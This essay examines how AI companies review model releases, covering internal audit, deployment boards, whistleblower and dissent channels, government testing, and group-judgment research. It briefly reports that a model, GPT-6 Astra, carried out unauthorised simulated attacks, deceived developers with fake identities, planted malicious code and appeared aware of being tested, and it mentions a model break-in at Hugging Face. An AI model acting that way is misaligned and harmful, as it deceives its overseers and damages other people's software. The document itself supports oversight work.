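The idea is part of the Three Lines Model, which is especially popular in finance. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives them expert help and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are working. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may say what they think the directors want to hear. If the chief risk officer reports that a danger is small, the head of internal audit can warn the board that the method behind the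 estimate is flawed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could probably use this help, since its members work part-time and have no publicly known staff of their own.

At an AI company, the auditors could examine how staff choose tests and find out what rival developers test for. They could try to predict later test results from early ones, to judge how reliable the tests are as a guide to real behaviour. They could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. By attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents, they could learn whether the company follows its safety framework or only completes the paperwork. As of 2024, Schuett knew of no frontier developer with such an audit function.

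Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, since well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. Accountants also know how to read the records that fraud leaves, but nobody has an equally settled method for auditing a frontier model, as Schuett acknowledges. Any method that is developed may soon be out of date.

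Schuett acknowledges three other limits. The first is friction. Executives and researchers may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and may resist them if they fear exposure. Audits could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, and if the board had ordered better methods and a new assessment, the release could have slipped by more weeks or months. Schuett thinks such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company. Still, auditors can do much of their work between launches, because they assess the company's methods more than any one model. If they find in March that a biology test is unreliable, staff can replace it before a model due in June.

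Capture is harder to deal with, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Schuett therefore wants external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards as well. The last limit is a shortage of people who know both auditing and AI. Developers could teach AI to auditors or auditing to AI specialists, and Schuett recommends a mix of the two.

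Even a capable and independent auditor may start to approve things out of habit. Schuett mentions a concern from research on external audit that an organisation may care more about being seen to be audited than about the substance of the audit. A board could guard against this by asking what each audit changed. It could also occasionally have someone plant a known error in a test report and see whether the auditors find it.

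### A testing team and a board that decides

An auditor advises the board but does not decide on releases. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues designed a pair of bodies in which reviewers can decide on internal deployment, when a company's own staff start using a model. They don't extend the design to public release.

The company first commits to "tripwires", test results that would require it to act. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff then tests the model, applies any technical restrictions on its use, and writes a report for an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board can consult outside experts and makes the final decision on whether the company may use the model internally. If the board approves, it writes the policy on who may use the model and for what. Later, it reviews how people are using the model, audits their permissions, and can ask for new tests.

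This arrangement separates the people who produce the evidence from the people who judge it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also judges evidence prepared by others, but it only advises, whereas the overseeing board would decide. A company could use the same arrangement for public releases, though the board would need wider expertise, because a public launch raises many dangers besides the two that Stix and colleagues concentrate on, loss of control over AI and a hidden concentration of power.

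The tripwires partly address the complaint that review is slow, because a model that triggers none of them needs no extra safeguards. But someone still has to run the tests, and a company could set the tripwires so high that hardly any model triggers them.

The board's membership matters as much as its powers. Stix and colleagues suggest either independent experts appointed by the company or, for models that concern national security, officials from selected government agencies. They think outsiders would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. But a company that appoints its reviewers can choose agreeable ones and replace the rest. Stix and colleagues concede that an external board may fail if others can disband it or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's former board as an example. In 2023 its directors used their formal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but after protests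 inside and outside the company he got his job back and some of them had to resign.

### Outside reviewers, secrecy and selection

Every additional reader of a safety report could leak it, and some reports describe how to misuse a model. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Stix and colleagues propose that outside experts sign confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, travel to the company and test the model in a secure room that they can't take anything out of.

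These measures should make leaks much less likely, but a confidentiality agreement may also forbid public criticism, which is usually the only way an outside reviewer who can't block a release can influence it. It would help to agree in advance on someone the reviewer may warn. In the Apollo design, the board can pass information to selected employees and government agencies, so a serious warning could reach people outside the company without becoming public.

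A company can also choose outside reviewers for their leniency. Two California bills that Lehane endorsed in September 2026, after both had passed the legislature, address parts of this problem. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations as qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and set rules for their independence, transparency and accountability. Designation would screen out unqualified assessors, but a company could still pick the most lenient of those that qualified. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessor itself.

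### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to CTech's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, different groups had taken over areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

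An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for the three risk areas all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story and apologised, saying it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article that The Next Web updated with the denial, Constantin (2026) notes that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin adds that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate risk areas.

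Whom these specialists answer to and whether anyone considers the risks together matter more for broad review than whether "disbanded" is the right word. CTech reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development. Specialists who work alongside the developers may well learn of problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to oppose a launch that their closest colleagues want. Constantin originally wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain has that picture, but one executive with three subordinates is a narrower check than a team whose members question each other's work.

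The company had also lost experienced people. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its safety teams, had left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete that Agarwal was leading the Safety Advisory Group. New leaders may not know why their predecessors distrusted a particular test, even if they are just as strict.

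The restructured organisation could still stop a model's release. About six weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests, and Jain explained the decision. This single case concerned the model's own behaviour, so it is little evidence of how well OpenAI now reviews other risks, such as biological ones.

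### Why a company should not decide alone

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for shelving the model but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. All the bodies described so far could exist in a system where each company decides for itself. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

One reason is that having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money. After OpenAI announced the delay, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The announcement also came just before OpenAI's annual developer event. Jackson adds that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and to disclose incidents properly, which makes it hard to trust what the company says it is doing now.

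The argument about competitors is more general, because it would hold even if OpenAI were entirely trustworthy. A careful company bears the whole cost of delaying a safe model and much of the cost of delaying an unsafe one, while a rival can take its customers by releasing a similar model. If that happens, the public may be no safer for the delay. A rule that binds every developer could solve this problem, but better internal review can't.

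OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning. Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing risk, and he called for mandatory national requirements, including common testing and independent assessment. Unlike Jackson, he did not propose that officials approve each release. OpenAI also has an interest in how Congress writes the requirements, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but Lehane would apply them only to the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable models.

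Governments can hire people with the knowledge to judge a frontier model, which partly answers Elon Musk's objection that officials lack it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, has shown that it can test such models skilfully. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. As Jackson recounts, it created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. However, the institute had no power to hold the model back, and its report came out after OpenAI had released it.

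### Government testing before release

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Donald Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test early versions of their models before public release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models.

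The White House reviewed that framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but declined to publish it. Fortune journalist Nolan (2026) wrote that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. A company that knows the reviewers' criteria can prepare for them, while a smaller rival has to guess. The government has good reason to keep some test questions secret, since companies could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. It could still publish who reviews a model, how long they have and what standard they apply.

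### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on AI safety. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding", but leaves room for federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports.

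The accord closely resembles the Three Lines Model, with outside auditors added. Its critics object that it is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president, by contrast, presented cooperation with the companies as better than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

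On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, but it faces no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

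If the companies keep to these dates, more people who don't build the models will examine how the companies control them. This would broaden review, but an auditor who monitors safety may be able to report a problem without being able to stop a release. Each company also hires its own auditor. An audit normally compares a company's practice with existing criteria, but these companies are due to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the control standards. Specific standards would let an auditor show that a company has failed to meet them, but almost any company could pass if the standards are vague.

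## The case for one decision-maker and a protected right to dissent

An auditor who can report a problem but can't stop a release has about as much power as an employee who objects to the release. A company could respond by giving more people a veto, but this would mistakenly hold up more releases. It could instead leave the decision with one person, who can act quickly, and require that person to hear, record and answer objections before the model is released.

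Under this arrangement, objectors don't have to agree with each other or win over the decision-maker, so extra objectors add little delay. A tester whose manager has left a worrying result out of a summary can still get it to the person who decides. A signed objection on file also changes the decision-maker's incentives, because it makes a wrongly approved release easier to trace to them. This could make them too cautious, since nobody wants to explain later why they ignored a warning, and some safe models would then go unreleased.

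### Three functions of dissent

A dissent channel is a formal way for staff to record disagreement with a decision and be entitled to an answer. People often confuse it with a whistleblowing hotline or a veto. Suppose a company's rules require a laboratory test of a model's biological knowledge, and one of the testers is unhappy about the coming release. She may know that her colleagues skipped the test, or she may think that they ran it exactly as the rules require but that it was too easy to show anything. In either case, she may want the company to delay the release until someone runs the test properly.

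If an employee objects to a model's release because her colleagues skipped a required test, she is reporting a broken rule and needs an investigator to establish what happened. If she objects because she thinks the test was too easy, she disagrees with a judgement and needs a reply from whoever made it, since an investigator would find no broken rule. To delay the release, she needs authority, which neither an investigator nor a reply can give her.

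Companies and lawmakers have focused mostly on how employees report broken rules. An employee who calls a misconduct hotline to say that a test was too easy may therefore learn only that no one broke a rule.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

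That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable to the public, but that confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that might be ignoring the problem. It also argued that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, because the law focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

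The letter asked companies to accept four principles. First, a company would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with equity the critic had already earned. Second, it would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Third, it would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also speak to the public as long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous route first once an adequate one existed.

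Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it later. This covers a lot of ordinary disagreement about whether a model is safe enough. But the four Right to Warn principles only protect people who raise concerns. They don't require anyone to respond, and they don't give any employee the power to hold back a model.

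### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI introduced an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026), and published its internal whistleblowing policy that October. In January 2026 it replaced the original three-page policy with a thirteen-page version. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" separately.

Misconduct at OpenAI includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. An employee can report it to a manager, the Compliance team, HR, the legal department or the Integrity Line, among others. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and, if the allegation is credible, assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The employee should normally receive an update within 30 days. For complaints such as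 retaliation, the company may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI staff can raise safety concerns about weak safeguards, a gap in red teaming or a new capability that worries them, even if no rule has been broken. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can also take them to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

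This is the closest thing OpenAI has to a dissent channel. However, the review aims to determine whether the right people are deciding on the basis of "sufficient information". If the tester's complaint is that the decision-makers had all the information and misjudged it, Compliance can close the matter without anyone discussing whether she was right. Compliance must tell her when the review is over, but the person who made the decision doesn't have to explain it. The procedure for safety concerns doesn't include the deadlines that apply to misconduct reports, and OpenAI stresses that it is not a formal investigation.

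It may also be hard to tell which route applies. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional violation of safety policy is misconduct. A tester who finds a skipped test may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had criticised the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged the new version the most comprehensive among frontier developers and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It still found no way for employees to appeal an outcome or go directly to the board's safety committee, and little detail on how independent Compliance is from executives. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

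### Anthropic's reports and feedback

Anthropic's noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy of December 2025 covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic said that separate policies, which it had not published, covered other kinds of wrongdoing.

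The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy also lets staff report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and the recipients of any report about the officer's conduct must include a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting confirmed breaches and documenting its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and is told promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly, which meets an important part of the letter's first principle.

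The officer's two roles may still conflict. An employee who reports that a release broke the policy is often questioning a decision the officer approved. Whether that counts as a complaint about the officer's conduct is unclear, so the employee would be wise to report to the other executive.

Staff who think the company has followed its rules but reached the wrong conclusion can instead object through the internal feedback on the draft Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive this feedback, so an objection can reach people who have power over the CEO even if the CEO rejects it. But the policy doesn't require anyone to answer it, and because Risk Reports are not tied to launches, the feedback may come months before or after the release that worries an employee.

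### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) turns some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. According to AIWI, a developer must provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the whistleblower monthly during an investigation, and report on whistleblowing to its officers and directors each quarter. AIWI didn't find the monthly or quarterly requirement in OpenAI's policy, though the company may meet both in practice.

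SB 53 protects employees who report a breach of the act. It also protects employees who warn of danger, but only if the danger is "catastrophic", meaning it could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. An employee who expects a model to cause serious but smaller harm would be protected only if they could report a breach of the act.

The European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers who report within the company or to an authority. It protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example when an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models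 to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could perhaps present a serious disagreement about safeguards as a suspected breach. The law probably wouldn't protect milder disagreement.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected someone at OpenAI who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. Most protections for private-sector employees cover particular categories of wrongdoing, and a prediction that a model might escape a test doesn't easily fit those categories.

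The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Courts have applied this standard to government employees for decades without requiring the danger to be catastrophic. Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if they suffered retaliation, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

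Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. Twenty-two groups later backed it in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in that committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress has to pass a defence bill each year, so the amendment had a better chance of a vote, but it was still only a proposal in August.

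California's rules may not survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft in the House would override state AI laws for three years. If it displaced SB 53's whistleblower provisions, employees would depend on whatever protections Congress enacted instead.

| Channel | Broken rule | Disagreement with a judgement | Who receives it |
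|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Yes | No | Managers, Compliance and others |
| OpenAI, safety concerns | Yes, including breaches of the Preparedness Framework | Yes, but the decision-maker need not answer | Compliance, which may pass it to leadership, the SAG or a board committee |
| Anthropic, noncompliance reports | Yes | No | Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a board member |
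| Anthropic, Risk Report feedback | Not its main purpose | Yes, but nobody need answer | CEO and the officer, then the board and the trust |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if the danger is catastrophic | The company or the state's attorney general |
| EU AI Act and directive | Yes | Only as a suspected breach | The company or public authorities |
| Proposed federal act | Yes | Only if the danger is substantial and specific | A manager, Congress or the Justice Department |

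None of these channels lets an employee stop a release. At best, a report reaches someone who can, such as OpenAI's board, and they still have to choose to act.

### Making dissent mandatory

All these channels depend on someone coming forward. A company could instead require dissent as part of each release decision, so that raising an objection becomes routine work and carries less personal risk.

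Direct access to the board has the clearest support among the possible designs. Hilton and colleagues asked for anonymous access for employees in 2024, and AIWI lists the lack of direct access as a gap in OpenAI's policy. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports to the board, which would give professional auditors the same access. A board of part-time directors could not handle every complaint about a borderline test result, so it would probably need staff to sort them. Those staff could filter out inconvenient objections unless they also reported to the board.

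A company could also require anyone who has examined the evidence and disagrees with the recommendation to explain why in the release file, and require the decision-maker to reply in writing before the release. Anthropic's Risk Report feedback comes close but doesn't require a reply. The reply matters because it shows whether the decision-maker understood the objection. The board would learn little from "We considered this and are comfortable," but it could check a reply saying that a tester's attack no longer works and giving the date of the new test.

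If nobody objects, the company could assign someone to make the best case against release. This would help when everyone is tired or the staff with doubts are junior. But the person assigned might not believe the case, and colleagues would know this. The next section describes experiments on devil's advocates that bear on whether this weakens the effect.

The company could also publish the dissent in the system card, as courts publish dissenting opinions. Readers would then know whether the company's own specialists agreed that the model was safe enough. Anthropic already asks its outside reviewers to state publicly whether they disagree with the Risk Report's key claims, and why. It could ask employees to do the same, although some would write less frankly for the public than for the CEO, and the company would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

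Reviews under these designs need not take long. A company could open the release file to staff on a Monday, accept objections until Wednesday evening and have the decision-maker answer by Friday. If an objection required a new test, the decision-maker could delay the release to run it, or proceed with the release and explain why the test could wait. The board would receive the objections and answers with the decision.

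### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they might lose. But if leaving is easy, those who care most about the problem may leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

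Some employees voice their disagreement before they resign. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in 2024. He had disagreed with the company's leadership about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as quoted by Fortune (2024). At least four senior figures publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page resignation letter.

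Jacob Coxon's exit drew far more attention. A reporter who interviewed him said on TPT, a public television station, that he had trained models at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, attracted by its reputation for safety. He resigned on September 8, 2026, after four months at Anthropic, and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

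Coxon twice chose what Hirschman called exit, first leaving one company for a competitor that seemed better, then giving up on both. A dissent channel at Anthropic probably would not have kept him, because he objected to the whole enterprise, and no answer about a particular model could have settled that objection. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems.

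Neither company immediately answered a request for comment, but people at Anthropic soon replied in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger could say this openly and stay at the company. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, CEO Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but his published plan was to continue development. Anthropic thus heard and answered the objection without stopping. A right to dissent guarantees no more than this, and someone who thinks the work itself is unacceptable may reasonably find it inadequate.

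David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). His departure is relevant to release decisions because the person who compiles the safety evidence is unusually well placed to notice when the conclusions don't match it. A written minority view from someone in that job would be valuable, but the company can get one only while that person works there.

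On October 8, 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Two years earlier, he had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies to let staff speak more freely. Mass departures of safety-minded staff could slow a company that needs them and would show the public how serious the problem is. They would also leave release decisions to colleagues who worry less. Having one decision-maker and protecting dissent therefore works only if enough cautious people stay, and they have little reason to stay if their objections never change a decision.

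### Ritual, leaks, retaliation and delay

Requiring an objection in every release file can turn dissent into a formality. Staff will learn to write harmless objections, and the decision-maker will learn to skim them. The file would then seem to show that someone had challenged the decision when nobody seriously had. A company could make this less likely by checking after six months which objections had proved right. The board could also ask how often an objection had led to a new test, a safeguard or a delay. If none had over dozens of releases, that would suggest the company was ignoring objections, unless its models were exceptionally safe.

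Leaks are a more serious worry for the company, as they are with outside reviewers, because a frank objection may describe how to defeat a safeguard. Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from the wider category of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and safety work that gives no competitive advantage. With this distinction, a company can protect its trade secrets without hiding that its testers disagreed. But the distinction doesn't cover instructions for misuse, which may be dangerous without being commercially valuable, so a dissent system needs separate protection for those.

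Companies may also fear that a written warning will turn up in a lawsuit, so they could send objections through their lawyers and claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that rules out claiming privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. An employee who later alleged retaliation might then struggle to obtain the evidence.

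Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule it out either, and that uncertainty alone may keep her colleagues quiet.

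According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start internally, including 75% of those in the commission's successful cases in 2021, so the 95% figure alone is weak evidence against internal channels. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would face about six times the risk of others ((95/75) ÷ (5/25) ≈ 6.3). They describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Internal reporters plausibly do face a higher risk, because an employer can punish only someone it knows about.

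Anonymity offers limited protection in a small team. If three people ran a biology test, an objection based on its unpublished results has three possible authors. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment such as isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a resentful manager could describe a punishment in those terms. Requiring several people to comment on each release would help, because a manager can't easily single out an objector when the others also have to write something.

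Delay is easier to control, provided that nobody can keep a decision open by raising new objections. OpenAI's rule against filibusters in the SAG deals with the same problem. A fixed deadline for objections and one written answer to each would let the decision-maker proceed. Ordinary whistleblowing deadlines are too slow for this. Under a rule that requires monthly updates, an employee who objects a week before a launch could receive the first update after the model is released.

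## Whether groups judge risk better than individuals

Broad review and protected dissent both rest on the idea that a decision improves when more people contribute to it. Mathematicians have worked out when this should happen, and psychologists have tested it on thousands of small groups. Groups sometimes judge better than their members, but in many experiments they did no better than a typical member would have done alone, even though together they had all the facts they needed.

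### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for group judgment is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It applies when people choose between two answers, each person is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority of the group is more likely to be right than one person, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

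If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). A majority of five is right 84% of the time, so the first two extra reviewers add eight percentage points and the next two add only five. A larger panel does worse on dangers that reviewers tend to misjudge. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

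Independence is the harder condition to meet, because the people reviewing a release mostly read the same test results. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels. Jurors who see the same evidence can all be misled by it.

Suppose a company's tests give a misleading picture of one model in five. Each reviewer reaches the right answer five times in six when the tests are sound, but only once in six when they mislead. Each reviewer is then right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6). A majority of three is right 76% of the time, compared with 78% if the reviewers' errors were independent, and a majority of five is right 78% of the time, compared with 84%. Adding more reviewers can't raise accuracy above 80%, because most of them are wrong together when the tests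 mislead. If reviewers shared every blind spot, five of them would always agree and would be right 70% of the time, the same as one reviewer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a basic tension between the theorem's two conditions, which the example illustrates. The reviewers' errors are independent among the models with misleading tests, but the reviewers do much worse than chance on those models. Across all the models, they do better than chance, but their errors are no longer independent. The company would gain more from one reviewer who ran a different test than from ten who read the same report.

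### Majorities and vetoes

A release review is quite different from a jury's vote because the reviewers are looking for flaws that most of them will probably miss. A reviewer who finds nothing therefore gives only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each catches a serious flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to 5% of sound releases. If any of them can veto a release, a flawed model gets through only when all five miss the flaw. That happens 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the group catches 83% of serious flaws. All five approve a sound model 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the group blocks 23% of sound releases. The table compares this veto rule with other rules for the same reviewers.

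| Rule | Flawed releases stopped | Sound releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of five can veto | 83% | 23% |
| Two of five must object | 47% | 2% |
| Three of five must object | 16% | 0.1% |

A majority vote catches fewer flaws than one reviewer working alone, because the majority usually overrules the person who noticed the problem. A company that wants to find rare flaws should therefore not decide by majority vote.

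Whether the veto is worth its false holds depends on how common flaws are and how much harm each kind of error does. If one release in ten has a serious flaw, then among 100 releases five reviewers with vetoes would stop about 8 of the 10 flawed models and 20 of the 90 sound ones. That is about three extra false holds for each extra flaw caught, compared with a single reviewer. The extra holds are justified if the flaw could help someone start an epidemic, but not if it makes the model rude.

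The company can improve the trade-off between stopping flawed releases and stopping sound ones if an objection triggers a further test instead of an automatic hold. If that test were right 90% of the time, the group would stop 75% of flawed releases and only 2% of sound ones. Nobody knows how accurate such a test would be for a frontier model, and for some dangers no good test exists. But the calculation shows why investigating a lone objection can be better than automatically holding the release or letting the majority overrule the objector.

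Shared blind spots are even more harmful here than under majority voting. If all five reviewers overlook the same flaws, they still catch only 30%. But their false alarms may be unrelated, since one reviewer may worry about a strange test result and another about an unfamiliar feature. In that case, the company stops 23% of its sound releases without catching any more flaws than it would with a single reviewer.

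### Facts that only one member has

Reviewers who meet can share what they know as well as vote, so a panel might find the right answer even if every member arrived with the wrong one. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether groups do this. University students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad. The other two each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

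Stasser and Titus gave every member of 18 groups all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, they divided the information so that each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and each read a different two. Together, the members had A's complete profile, and they had been warned that other members might have information they lacked. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

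Before the discussion, the students had written down their preferences. Among those who had read everything, 67% preferred A, so their groups did better than the average member, much as Condorcet would have expected. Among those with partial information, about 23% preferred A, and their groups did no better than the average member.

Stasser and Titus attributed the failure to what people choose to mention. A fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, students with partial information remembered more good points about the winner than before, although most had read those points at the start.

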